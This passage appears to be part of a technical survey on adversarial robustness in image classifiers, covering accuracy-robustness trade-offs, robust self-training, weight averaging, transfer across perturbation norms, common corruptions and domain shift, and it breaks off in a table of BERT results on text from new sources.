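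Suppose each of 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other. Each has the right sign 51% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

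No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high accuracy under attack here. One with 99% clean accuracy mislabels at most 1% of examples, so it must correctly label at least four-fifths of the 5% whose strong feature is wrong. It can only do that by using the weak features to override the strong one. After the attack, an example whose strong feature is right looks just like an example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore mislabels at least four-fifths of the attacked examples whose strong feature is right, and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. This limit comes from the distribution, so more data would not raise it.

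Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. When they used ordinary training on only the features that correlated fairly well with the label, the classifier was robust. Adding weaker features raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about the much larger loss of clean accuracy on photographs, because adversarially trained deep networks lose almost none on digits.

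### Too few training examples

A robust classifier may also need more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes whose features have opposite means and a lot of noise. Suppose each of 10,000 features has a mean of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use a single positive example as its weights. Its average score on a new positive example is about 10,000, almost four standard deviations above zero, so it is nearly always right.

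Those weights are mostly noise, however, and their average size is about 4.1. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.25 lowers the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 10,200, and accuracy falls to about one half. Averaging 25 examples reduces the average size to about 1.2. The same attack then lowers the score by only 2,900, and the classifier is still nearly always right.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that in this setting, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features for any learning algorithm, while one example is enough for clean accuracy. This helps explain why their CIFAR-10 network fit the attacked training images but had only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. It does not explain why robust training lowers clean accuracy.

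*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation in which even correctly labelled extra examples can make predictions worse. Suppose the true rule for predicting a number from three inputs has weights (4, 0, 1), and the training data contain one example, (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learning method picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 4. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (2, 2, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is off by 2. If the inputs are uncorrelated, and the average square is 1 for the first input and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 16 to 44. With enough varied examples, only the true weights would fit.

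On this account, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, mainly on digits, and began to reduce it as they added more. The loss of accuracy might rise and then fall as the training set grows, but CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few to show where it would end up.

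Results from later networks trained on generated images support the data explanation. The best of these networks, from Bartoldson and colleagues, has about the same clean accuracy (93.7%) as Yang and colleagues' ordinary network. However, an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same images might well score higher.

### Classes that are far enough apart

Yang and colleagues argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on common image datasets. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distances, leaving out a few duplicates and very noisy images in the last two datasets.

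| Dataset | Test image to training image | Training image to training image | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

If two images are 0.212 apart, an attacker who can move each by 0.031 cannot make them identical. Yang and colleagues prove that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under any change of up to r. This classifier measures the distance from an image to the region each class occupies and picks the nearest class. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap, so the theorem does not apply.

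However, the measurements cover only finite datasets, while the theorem requires separation between the full class regions. Samples with many pixels also tend to be far apart. Among 50,000 images of random static the size of CIFAR-10's, even the closest pair would differ by about 0.9 in some pixel value. If we labeled these images at random, the classes would look well separated, but nobody could predict the label of a new image. The table therefore shows that the data are compatible with a robust and accurate classifier, but not that a network can learn one from 50,000 examples.

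Yang and colleagues blame the shortfall on current training methods, particularly their poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images, 16 points above its test accuracy, compared with a gap of 6 points for ordinary training. They tried dropout as a remedy, which on SVHN raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, about half of the way to the ordinary network's 96.7%, and its accuracy under 10-step PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, the most robust TRADES network gained almost 4 points under attack but only 0.2 points of clean accuracy, and stayed 9 points behind ordinary training.

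Wang and Liu (2025) also blame the method in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*. They compared an adversarially trained network's logits before and after an attack, and found that the logits changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that adversarial training over-learns the hard images, flattening the output around them without moving the decision boundary away. Their remedy adds a term that makes the output change steadily along the line from the clean image to the attacked one, and they report gains in both clean and robust accuracy. But their finding could have a simpler explanation than over-learning, because an image close to the boundary changes label after even a small change in its logits.

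### What recent theory settles

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that some conflict between clean accuracy and robustness remains for a broad class of problems. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and "cat" is the likelier label everywhere except in a strip of width 0.02, where "dog" has a probability of 60%. A classifier that ignores the strip misclassifies an extra 0.4% of inputs (0.02 × 0.2). A classifier that follows the strip avoids those errors, but an attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 can then flip its answer anywhere in the strip or within 0.01 of it, which is 4% of inputs. Even someone who knows the exact probabilities would therefore have to ignore the strip, and accept lower clean accuracy, to make the classifier robust.

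The trade-off between accuracy on clean data and accuracy under attack can be mild. In one case, a classifier has one input variable and n training examples, and attacks can change the input by at most 1/√n. If its clean error shrinks at the best possible rate, its excess error under attack is larger than necessary by a factor that grows like n^(1/24). Ignoring constants, that factor is about 1.8 for a million examples.

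Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs in distributionally adversarial training*, had already found a trade-off with unlimited data and computation in three simpler models, one of which had two overlapping bell-curve classes. Zhang, Peng and Yang also assume that inputs can fall anywhere in the space, which rules out the empty gaps between classes in Yang and colleagues' theorem. The results are compatible because a classifier can be perfectly accurate on both ordinary and slightly changed inputs when the classes are separated, but overlap can make this impossible, however much data there is.

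It is still unclear whether a network that classifies photographs must lose accuracy to become robust. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that people classify images accurately and do not notice such small changes, so a robust and accurate classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues note, however, that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. If so, a robust network would lose the accuracy those features provide.

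Network size is another part of the dispute. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) defines a classifier's stability as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It considers data with some unavoidable error, such as label noise, and classifiers that fit the training set better than any available classifier could fit the whole distribution. Under technical conditions, such a classifier's stability is, with high probability, at most about a constant times √(p/(nd)), where p is roughly the number of parameters, n the number of examples and d the number of input values. With as many parameters as examples, the bound is proportional to 1/√d, which is about 0.018 for CIFAR-10. To keep the bound from shrinking as d grows, a network needs on the order of n × d parameters, or about 150 million for CIFAR-10.

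The unknown constant makes that figure a rough guide at best, and d may really be the smaller number of dimensions in which natural images vary. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition, so a large enough network can still be fragile. It supports the view that some of the accuracy loss comes from the networks researchers have used, and it agrees with the finding by Mądry and colleagues that robust networks need more capacity.

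### Unlabelled images

If the problem is a shortage of data, unlabelled images may be enough to fix it. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) introduced closely related methods, now often called robust self-training. An ordinary network first trains on the labelled images and assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled ones. A second network then trains on both sets, with a loss that penalises the effect of worst-case input changes. Uesato and colleagues also tried a version that replaces the fixed pseudo-labels with a consistency term much like VAT's.

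*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) explains why pseudo-labels can suffice. In its toy problem, an ordinary model learns the overall trend from a few labeled points but is not robust. A robust model has to learn finer structure, which takes many more points, and the ordinary model can label these accurately enough to train it. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for linear regression without noise, robust self-training achieves the lowest possible robust error with no more clean error than ordinary training.

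On CIFAR-10, robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training at every labelled-set size tried. The gains were largest when the labelled set was small. On RobustBench, the network from Carmon and colleagues, which used 500,000 additional images, has 89.7% clean accuracy and 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES, without the extra images, has 84.9% and 53.1%. Even with the extra images, clean accuracy was several points below that of ordinary networks.

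### Training separately and averaging the weights

Some newer methods try to reduce the loss of accuracy without more data. In *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025), two networks of the same design train separately, one on clean images and the other on attacked ones. A third network holds a moving average of their weights. After a warm-up period, the method periodically copies the averaged weights back into both networks to stop them drifting too far apart. The averaged network is the final classifier, and it is no larger than an ordinary one.

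The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as clean accuracy / accuracy under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Method | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-32-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.3% / 44.4% | 87.3% / 46.1% |
| Equal weight on clean and attacked images | 87.3% / 40.1% | 89.3% / 44.8% |
| Friendly adversarial training (weaker attacks) | 87.7% / 43.1% | 89.7% / 44.7% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.9% / 40.3% | 87.2% / 49.8% |
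| Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ networks | 89.1% / 46.1% | 91.0% / 52.9% |

Mixing in clean images or weakening the attack raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, whereas Generalist improved both. The comparison probably overstates Generalist's advantage a little. TRADES is more robust at higher values of β, and averaging weights over time can reduce robust overfitting, so some of the gain may not come from training the networks separately. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the gains for a ResNet-50 were much smaller: clean accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.5%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.0% to 35.9%.

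### When adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

AdvProp uses adversarial examples mainly to raise clean accuracy, rather than to defend against attacks at test time. Cihang Xie, Mingxing Tan and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019). Its main change is to batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that shifts and rescales each internal feature using its mean and spread over the current batch. If a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, an evenly mixed batch has a mean of about 1, which is wrong for both. AdvProp trains on clean and attacked copies together but normalises them separately, with the rest of the weights shared. At test time, it uses only the normalisation for clean images.

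On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, by 0.7 points. Clean accuracy still fell when Tsipras and colleagues trained on batches containing both clean and adversarial images, so adding clean images is not enough to produce this gain. The separate statistics and the strength of the attack both seem to matter. AdvProp's attacks changed each pixel by at most 4/255, and smaller networks did better with weaker attacks.

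Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, generally do not use batch normalisation, so AdvProp does not apply to them directly. *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, 2021) keeps the mixture of clean and attacked images but changes the attack. The new attack combines changes at several scales, allowing larger shifts to whole blocks of pixels than to single pixels. Training also switches off the same random parts of the network for an image's clean and attacked copies. A medium-sized transformer's accuracy on clean ImageNet images rose by 1.8 percentage points.

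These gains do not show worst-case robustness. At test time, AdvProp discards the statistics it fitted to attacked images, and both methods compute part of the training loss on clean images. In the table above, giving clean images half the weight lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by more than 4 points. Both methods use the attack as data augmentation, much as early work on adversarial training proposed, and they avoid the loss of clean accuracy by not requiring the final classifier to withstand the strongest attacks.

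### Consistency training with full labels

Consistency training improves accuracy less when every image is labelled than when few are. When Laine and Aila trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the Π-model reduced the error rate from 6.05% to 5.56%. With only 4,000 labels, it reduced the error rate by more than 20 percentage points. The Π-model's shifts and mild noise rarely make an image hard to recognise, so training a classifier to give the same answer for two altered copies of an image seldom interferes with its accuracy.

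Larger changes can create that conflict. In Jeong and Shin's experiments with heavy noise, the consistency loss lowered the voting classifier's clean accuracy by almost 7 points.

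## Do they protect against perturbations absent from training?

Both methods give some protection against perturbations absent from training, but how much depends on how similar they are to the training ones. A classifier trained for robustness can do worse than an ordinary one on some kinds of image damage, such as fog. In all the tests below, the images come from the same source as the training images, and only the perturbation is new.

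### From one norm to another

An ℓ2 limit of 128/255, a common test setting on CIFAR-10, allows a ball of changes that only partly overlaps the cube used in ℓ∞ training at 8/255. An ℓ2 attacker can reach this limit by changing all 3,072 input values by about 2.3/255 each, 256 of them by 8/255 each, or a single one by 128/255. Of these, only the single-value change falls outside the cube. The cube also extends beyond the ball, with corners about 3.5 times as far from the image as the ball's surface. The largest ball that fits inside the cube has a radius of 8/255, so even perfect robustness to the training changes does not guarantee robustness at any larger ℓ2 limit.

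Training against changes measured in different norms can also favour different classifiers. For example, one linear classifier might have the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and another (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An ℓ2 change of 0.2 can lower either score by at most 0.2. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 can lower the first score by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 0.2. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all the inputs, and an ℓ1 change of 0.4 can lower the first score by at most 0.4 and the second by at most 0.2. Training against ℓ∞ changes therefore favours relying on a few inputs, while training against ℓ1 changes favours spreading the weight over many.

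Tack and colleagues tested how well ℓ∞ training at 8/255 protects against other attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under 100-step PGD at the end of training. The last column shows their full method, which adds AutoAugment and a consistency loss between attacked copies of an image.

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 (as in training) | 44.9% | 56.4% |
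| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 19.2% | 23.5% |
| ℓ2, 150/255 | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| ℓ2, 300/255 | 25.7% | 36.9% |
| ℓ1, 2000/255 | 46.0% | 58.7% |

The ℓ1 results are probably too high. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, point out that the usual ℓ1 version of PGD changes only one input value per step, so it is poor at finding changes that fool the network. They wrote an attack that changes many values at once. Under stronger ℓ1 attacks at the same limit, a network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 withstood both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks on only 16.4% of test images, compared with 71.0% for ℓ∞ attacks alone. The smaller training limit may explain part of the difference from the table.

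### Training against several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh prove that training on both kinds of change cannot always solve the problem. They use the example from Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. As before, an ℓ∞ change of 0.06 reverses the average of the weak features but cannot flip the strong one. An ℓ1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature from −1 to +1, but it shifts the average of the weak ones by at most 0.0002.

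After the ℓ∞ attack, a positive example usually has a positive strong feature and weak features that lean negative. A negative example after the ℓ1 attack can look exactly the same. No classifier can tell the two apart, so any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10. Separate networks trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of 2000/255 reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy against the attacks they were trained on. Tramèr and Boneh then trained one network on whichever attack did more damage to each image. It reached 61.1% when the attacker could choose either attack, about 5 points below the best result possible without a conflict.

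They also tried rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. A network trained only on ℓ∞ changes withstood both these attacks and ℓ∞ attacks on 8.7% of images, and training on both types raised this to 65.7%. An attacker who combined a smaller rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ change reduced it to 56.0%. Training on each type of change separately therefore protects less well against mixtures of them, and each added type increases the computation needed for training.

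Handwritten digits were harder to defend than photographs, even though the dataset is simple. A network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes together had only about 50% accuracy when the attacker could choose among them. This was partly because the network learned a pixel threshold, as the digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues did. The gradient at a black pixel was then zero, so the attacks used in training could not find the larger change that would cross the threshold, but attacks that do not use gradients did.

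Newer methods have improved on Tramèr and Boneh's training schemes. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced multi steepest descent (MSD), which tries a step in each norm at every stage of the attack and keeps the most damaging one. Wang and colleagues compared MSD with their own method, Generalist, which trains networks separately and averages their weights. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18.

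| Training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks only | 44.4% | 57.0% |
| Average loss over ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks | 39.5% | 61.3% |
| MSD | 46.1% | 59.0% |
| Generalist, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 networks | 46.2% | 65.1% |

Wang and colleagues call the mean of the two accuracies "union" robustness, and for Generalist it is 55.7%. Accuracy against an attacker who can choose either norm cannot exceed the lower of the two accuracies, 46.2%.

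### Common corruptions and image frequency

Most damage to images is not caused by an attacker. To measure its effect on classifiers, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C by applying 15 synthetic corruptions to test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as compression and lower contrast. Each has five levels of severity, and researchers usually average accuracy over all corruptions and levels. The benchmarks are meant to test unfamiliar damage, so a classifier should not be trained on the same corruptions.

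Adversarial training and Gaussian noise help with some of these corruptions and hurt with others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the pattern by spatial frequency, which is how rapidly a change varies across the image. For a row of four pixels, (+5, +5, +5, +5) is a low-frequency change and (+5, −5, +5, −5) is a high-frequency one. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally, blur mainly removes high frequencies, and fog and contrast changes act mostly on low ones.

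An ordinary network uses fine detail that people hardly see. When Yin and colleagues removed so much low-frequency content from ImageNet images that they looked nearly blank, a network trained and tested on them was still about 50% accurate. They argue that training with noise and adversarial training both teach a network to ignore such detail and depend more on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over severities. The "low-pass" network was trained without noise or attacks, but a filter removed fine detail from its inputs.

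| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

The filter alone produced the same pattern of gains and losses, which is good evidence for the explanation. In another test, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed ℓ2 length, restricted to certain frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks when the noise had only the lowest frequencies, but it did far worse than either when the noise had high frequencies.

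Adversarial training raised average accuracy by almost 4 points but worsened mean corruption error from 100 to 108. The two measures disagree because mean corruption error divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging. On brightness changes, for example, the error rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of about 2.5, which outweighs a large improvement on a corruption where the ordinary network did badly.

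Frequency alone does not determine which perturbations a network can resist. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy on the most severe fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because so much of the content of natural images is in the low ones. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to also depend on the dataset and the architecture.

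### Adversarial training with a smaller limit

Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 9 points less accurate than the ordinary one on uncorrupted images. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) showed that training with smaller perturbations avoids most of this loss. With a ResNet-18, ordinary training gave about 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and adversarial training at the usual limit of 8/255 gave 73.8%. A limit of 1/255 gave 82.7% and lowered clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.3%. The network most robust to attacks is therefore not the most accurate on corrupted images.

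An ℓ2 limit of 0.1 did slightly better, at 83.4%, although typical corruptions are about ten times that length. The benefit was much smaller on larger images from 100 ImageNet classes, where the best ℓ2 limit raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 48.4%. Kireev and colleagues chose the limits using the test corruptions, which could favour their method, but they report the same results with limits chosen on separate validation corruptions.

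They also found why training with Gaussian noise often works less well than it could. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 puts nearly every noisy CIFAR-10 image at a Euclidean distance of about 2.8 from the original. A network trained only on such images gets no examples closer to the originals, and its loss was higher on clean images than on noisy ones. Replacing half of the noisy images in each batch with clean ones raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. This is higher than the result for adversarial training, but CIFAR-10-C includes Gaussian noise, so not all of its corruptions were absent from this method's training.

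Fog and contrast remained a problem. Accuracy on both fell with adversarial training, with Gaussian noise and with a penalty on the loss gradient.

### What the consistency loss adds

AugMix, which mixes random image operations and penalises differences between the outputs, does better on corruptions than adversarial training with a small perturbation limit. Kireev and colleagues trained it with and without this consistency loss, which separates the loss's effect from that of the augmentation. The last row adds a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal features as well as the pixels.

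| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, small ℓ2 limit | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| AugMix without consistency loss | 86.6% | 52.3% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 88.6% | 59.3% |
| AugMix with consistency loss, plus feature-level attacks | 89.6% | 61.1% |

On CIFAR-10-C, augmentation accounts for 12 of AugMix's 14 points of improvement. On the larger images, 7 of the 11.8 points come from the consistency loss, which also raised clean accuracy from 86.7% to 88.4%. The feature-level attacks improved both results further, so the two approaches are not fully redundant.

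A consistency loss can also help a network that is already trained on attacks. In experiments by Tack and colleagues, the average error on CIFAR-10-C was 27.0% for ordinary training and 24.0% for standard adversarial training. AutoAugment reduced the adversarially trained network's error to 23.4%, and the consistency loss reduced it to about 22%.

AugMix leaves noise out of its operations, and it has the most room to improve on noise corruptions. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) uses much the same loss as stability training, but draws a new noise level for each copy, from zero up to a maximum, to keep the network from adapting to a single level. The paper reports gains of 4.2% to 18.4% on noise corruptions over adversarial training and several augmentation methods. When the method was combined with diverse augmentations,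 the gain across all corruptions was 3.7%. The scores exclude Gaussian noise but include closely related types, such as shot and speckle noise.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported accuracy on the most severe level of CIFAR-10-C of 75.2% for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training and 77.8% for a version of Generalist that averages networks trained on clean images, ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 attacks. They compared only adversarial methods, without AugMix or an ordinary network, so their results cannot show whether adversarial training has caught up with augmentation. Some of the other entries look doubtful. For example, MSD scored 82.9% on clean images but only 45.8% on corrupted ones, a far larger drop than for standard adversarial training.

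### Familiar and unfamiliar damage

Yin and colleagues tested more directly how well protection carries over by training networks on all but one of the corruptions they could generate during training, then testing each network on the omitted one. Compared with the ordinary network, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 94.5% on Gaussian blur and from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise, but the training data for these tests included other kinds of blur or noise. No other corruption in the set closely resembles fog, and accuracy on it rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, although the ordinary network's high accuracy also left less room for improvement.

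Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that augmentation helps most on corruptions that resemble it. An augmentation can therefore score well on CIFAR-10-C because it resembles some of the 15 corruptions, even if the classifier never trained on them. Kireev and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier augmentation methods. A high average on the benchmark is good evidence of protection against similar noise, blur and compression, but weaker evidence about kinds of damage absent from both the training images and the benchmark.

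## Does adversarial training improve accuracy in new domains?

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier less accurate in a new domain that it has seen no data from. The clearest exceptions are paintings, sculptures and other images in which surface texture is a poor guide to the class. Many of the favourable results come from studies that measure something else, either accuracy after the network has trained on labelled images from the new domain, or resistance to attacks there rather than accuracy on ordinary images.

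### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

Networks that are more accurate on familiar images also tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones, so a gain in a new domain may have nothing to do with robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found a way to separate the two. They tested 204 ImageNet networks, including 78 ordinary ones and 86 with training or designs meant to make them robust. For the ordinary networks, they fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on a new test set from accuracy on the standard one. They then defined

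effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is a network's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one. They also defined relative robustness, which is acc₂ minus the accuracy of the same network without the special training. A useful method should have positive values of both.

Suppose an ordinary network scores 76% on standard images and 64% on new ones, and adversarial training lowers these figures to 66% and 56%. If the curve predicts 52% on new images for a network with 66% standard accuracy, the adversarially trained network has an effective robustness of +4 points because it scores above that prediction. Its relative robustness is −8 points because it still gets fewer new images right than the ordinary network.

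One of the new test sets was ImageNetV2, which was built by repeating the process that produced ImageNet's own test images. People do about equally well on both, but every ordinary network did worse on ImageNetV2. Robustness to attacks had essentially no correlation (−0.05) with doing better than the curve predicted, and robustness to common corruptions had only a weak one (0.24). Among the more accurate networks, those that did better than predicted had mostly trained on much more data, and they gained only about 1 to 2 percentage points over the prediction. One network trained on 300 million images did not beat the prediction.

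Adversarial training looked better on video. Taori and colleagues scored networks on their worst answer among the frames around a chosen frame in each clip, which is a natural version of a small worst-case change. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of clips and 4.9 on another. However, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the ordinary versions were still more accurate on the worst frames.

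The most favourable results came from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. One network combined PGD training with a component that filters its internal features, and had effective robustness of 22.7 points and relative robustness of 5.7. AdvProp, which uses attacked images mainly to improve accuracy on unaltered images, had the highest accuracy of any network trained without extra data, at 57.8%.

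In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) found a similar advantage on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures in photographs but keeps the shapes. Neither network was trained on such images, but the adversarially trained one classified 20.1% of them correctly, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary one. They argue that adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape and less on texture. That should help when the texture changes, although 20.1% is still a poor result.

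### Training on several domains, testing on another

ImageNet networks train on a single source of data. In domain generalisation, a network usually trains on several domains, which gives it a chance to learn what they have in common, and the test is on one it has never seen. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, used this design on five datasets. Four come from DomainBed, a standard collection of such tests:

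- PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.
- OfficeHome contains everyday objects in four styles.
- VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets.
- TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from cameras in different places.

The fifth, CAMELYON17, comes from a collection called WILDS. The task is to detect tumours in tissue images from one hospital after training on images from four others.

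They started from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it in three ways: normally, with equal weight on clean and PGD-attacked images, and with TRADES. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 2/255. They chose the final version of each network using only images from the training domains. The table gives clean accuracy in the unseen domain. Its last two columns, calculated from their results, show how many points PGD training lowered accuracy in the unseen domain and in the training domains.

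| Dataset | Ordinary | PGD | TRADES | Cost of PGD, unseen domain | Cost of PGD, training domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2% | 75.3% | 72.3% | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| OfficeHome | 58.9% | 52.2% | 48.5% | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| VLCS | 74.6% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1% | 27.5% | 25.3% | 16.6 | 15.1 |
| CAMELYON17 | 93.6% | 91.4% | 90.5% | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robust training does not necessarily improve accuracy in an unseen domain. Their results are less favourable than this conclusion suggests, since both methods lowered accuracy on all five datasets. The hospital result is the least certain, because the 2.2-point difference is about as large as the variation between training runs.

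On four of the datasets, PGD training lowered accuracy nearly as much in the training domains as in the unseen one, so most of the drop in the unseen domain seems to be the usual loss of clean accuracy. On PACS, accuracy fell about 3 points more in the unseen domain than in the training domains. This is surprising after the results on ImageNet-R, because three of the four PACS domains are not photographs. One possible reason is that the ordinary network already depended less on photographic texture, because it had trained on at least two kinds of artwork.

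### Where adversarial training improved accuracy

In theory, adversarial training should help in domains very close to the training data. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) measures the gap between two domains by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far images have to move to turn one domain into the other. In its strictest version, the distance is set by the image that has to move furthest. For example, if a new scanner makes every pixel brighter by 2/255, its scans are at most 2/255 from the old ones in the ℓ∞ norm. A classifier with a low loss under every change of up to 2/255 must therefore have a low loss on the new scans.

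Yi and colleagues prove that this reasoning extends from the training images to the whole distribution, with an added term for the limited number of training examples. For CIFAR-10, that term is larger than the highest possible loss, so the theorem does not guarantee any particular accuracy. They state that the theorem does not apply to distant domains such as ImageNet-R, because most pixels differ between a photograph and a cartoon. Some later methods use perturbations shared by a whole domain or, as in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022), perturbations with a predetermined structure.

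Experiments on corrupted copies of familiar images are weak evidence about new domains. In one such experiment, ℓ∞ adversarial training raised average accuracy on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C from 57.8% to 73.8%, but it was weak on fog and contrast, as earlier studies had also found.

Their text experiments did change the source. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, with small worst-case changes to the numerical vectors that represent its words. They then tested it on text of another kind, such as long film reviews by ordinary viewers after training on short ones by experts. With ℓ∞ training, results improved on seven of the eight pairs of sources:

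| Training text | Test text | Ordinary | Adversarial, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert film reviews | Viewers' film reviews | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Viewers' film reviews | Expert film reviews | 87.0% | 88.1% |
| Telephone conversations | Letters | 82.5% | 84.1% |
| Telephone conversations | Face-to-face conversations | 81.6% | 83.6% |

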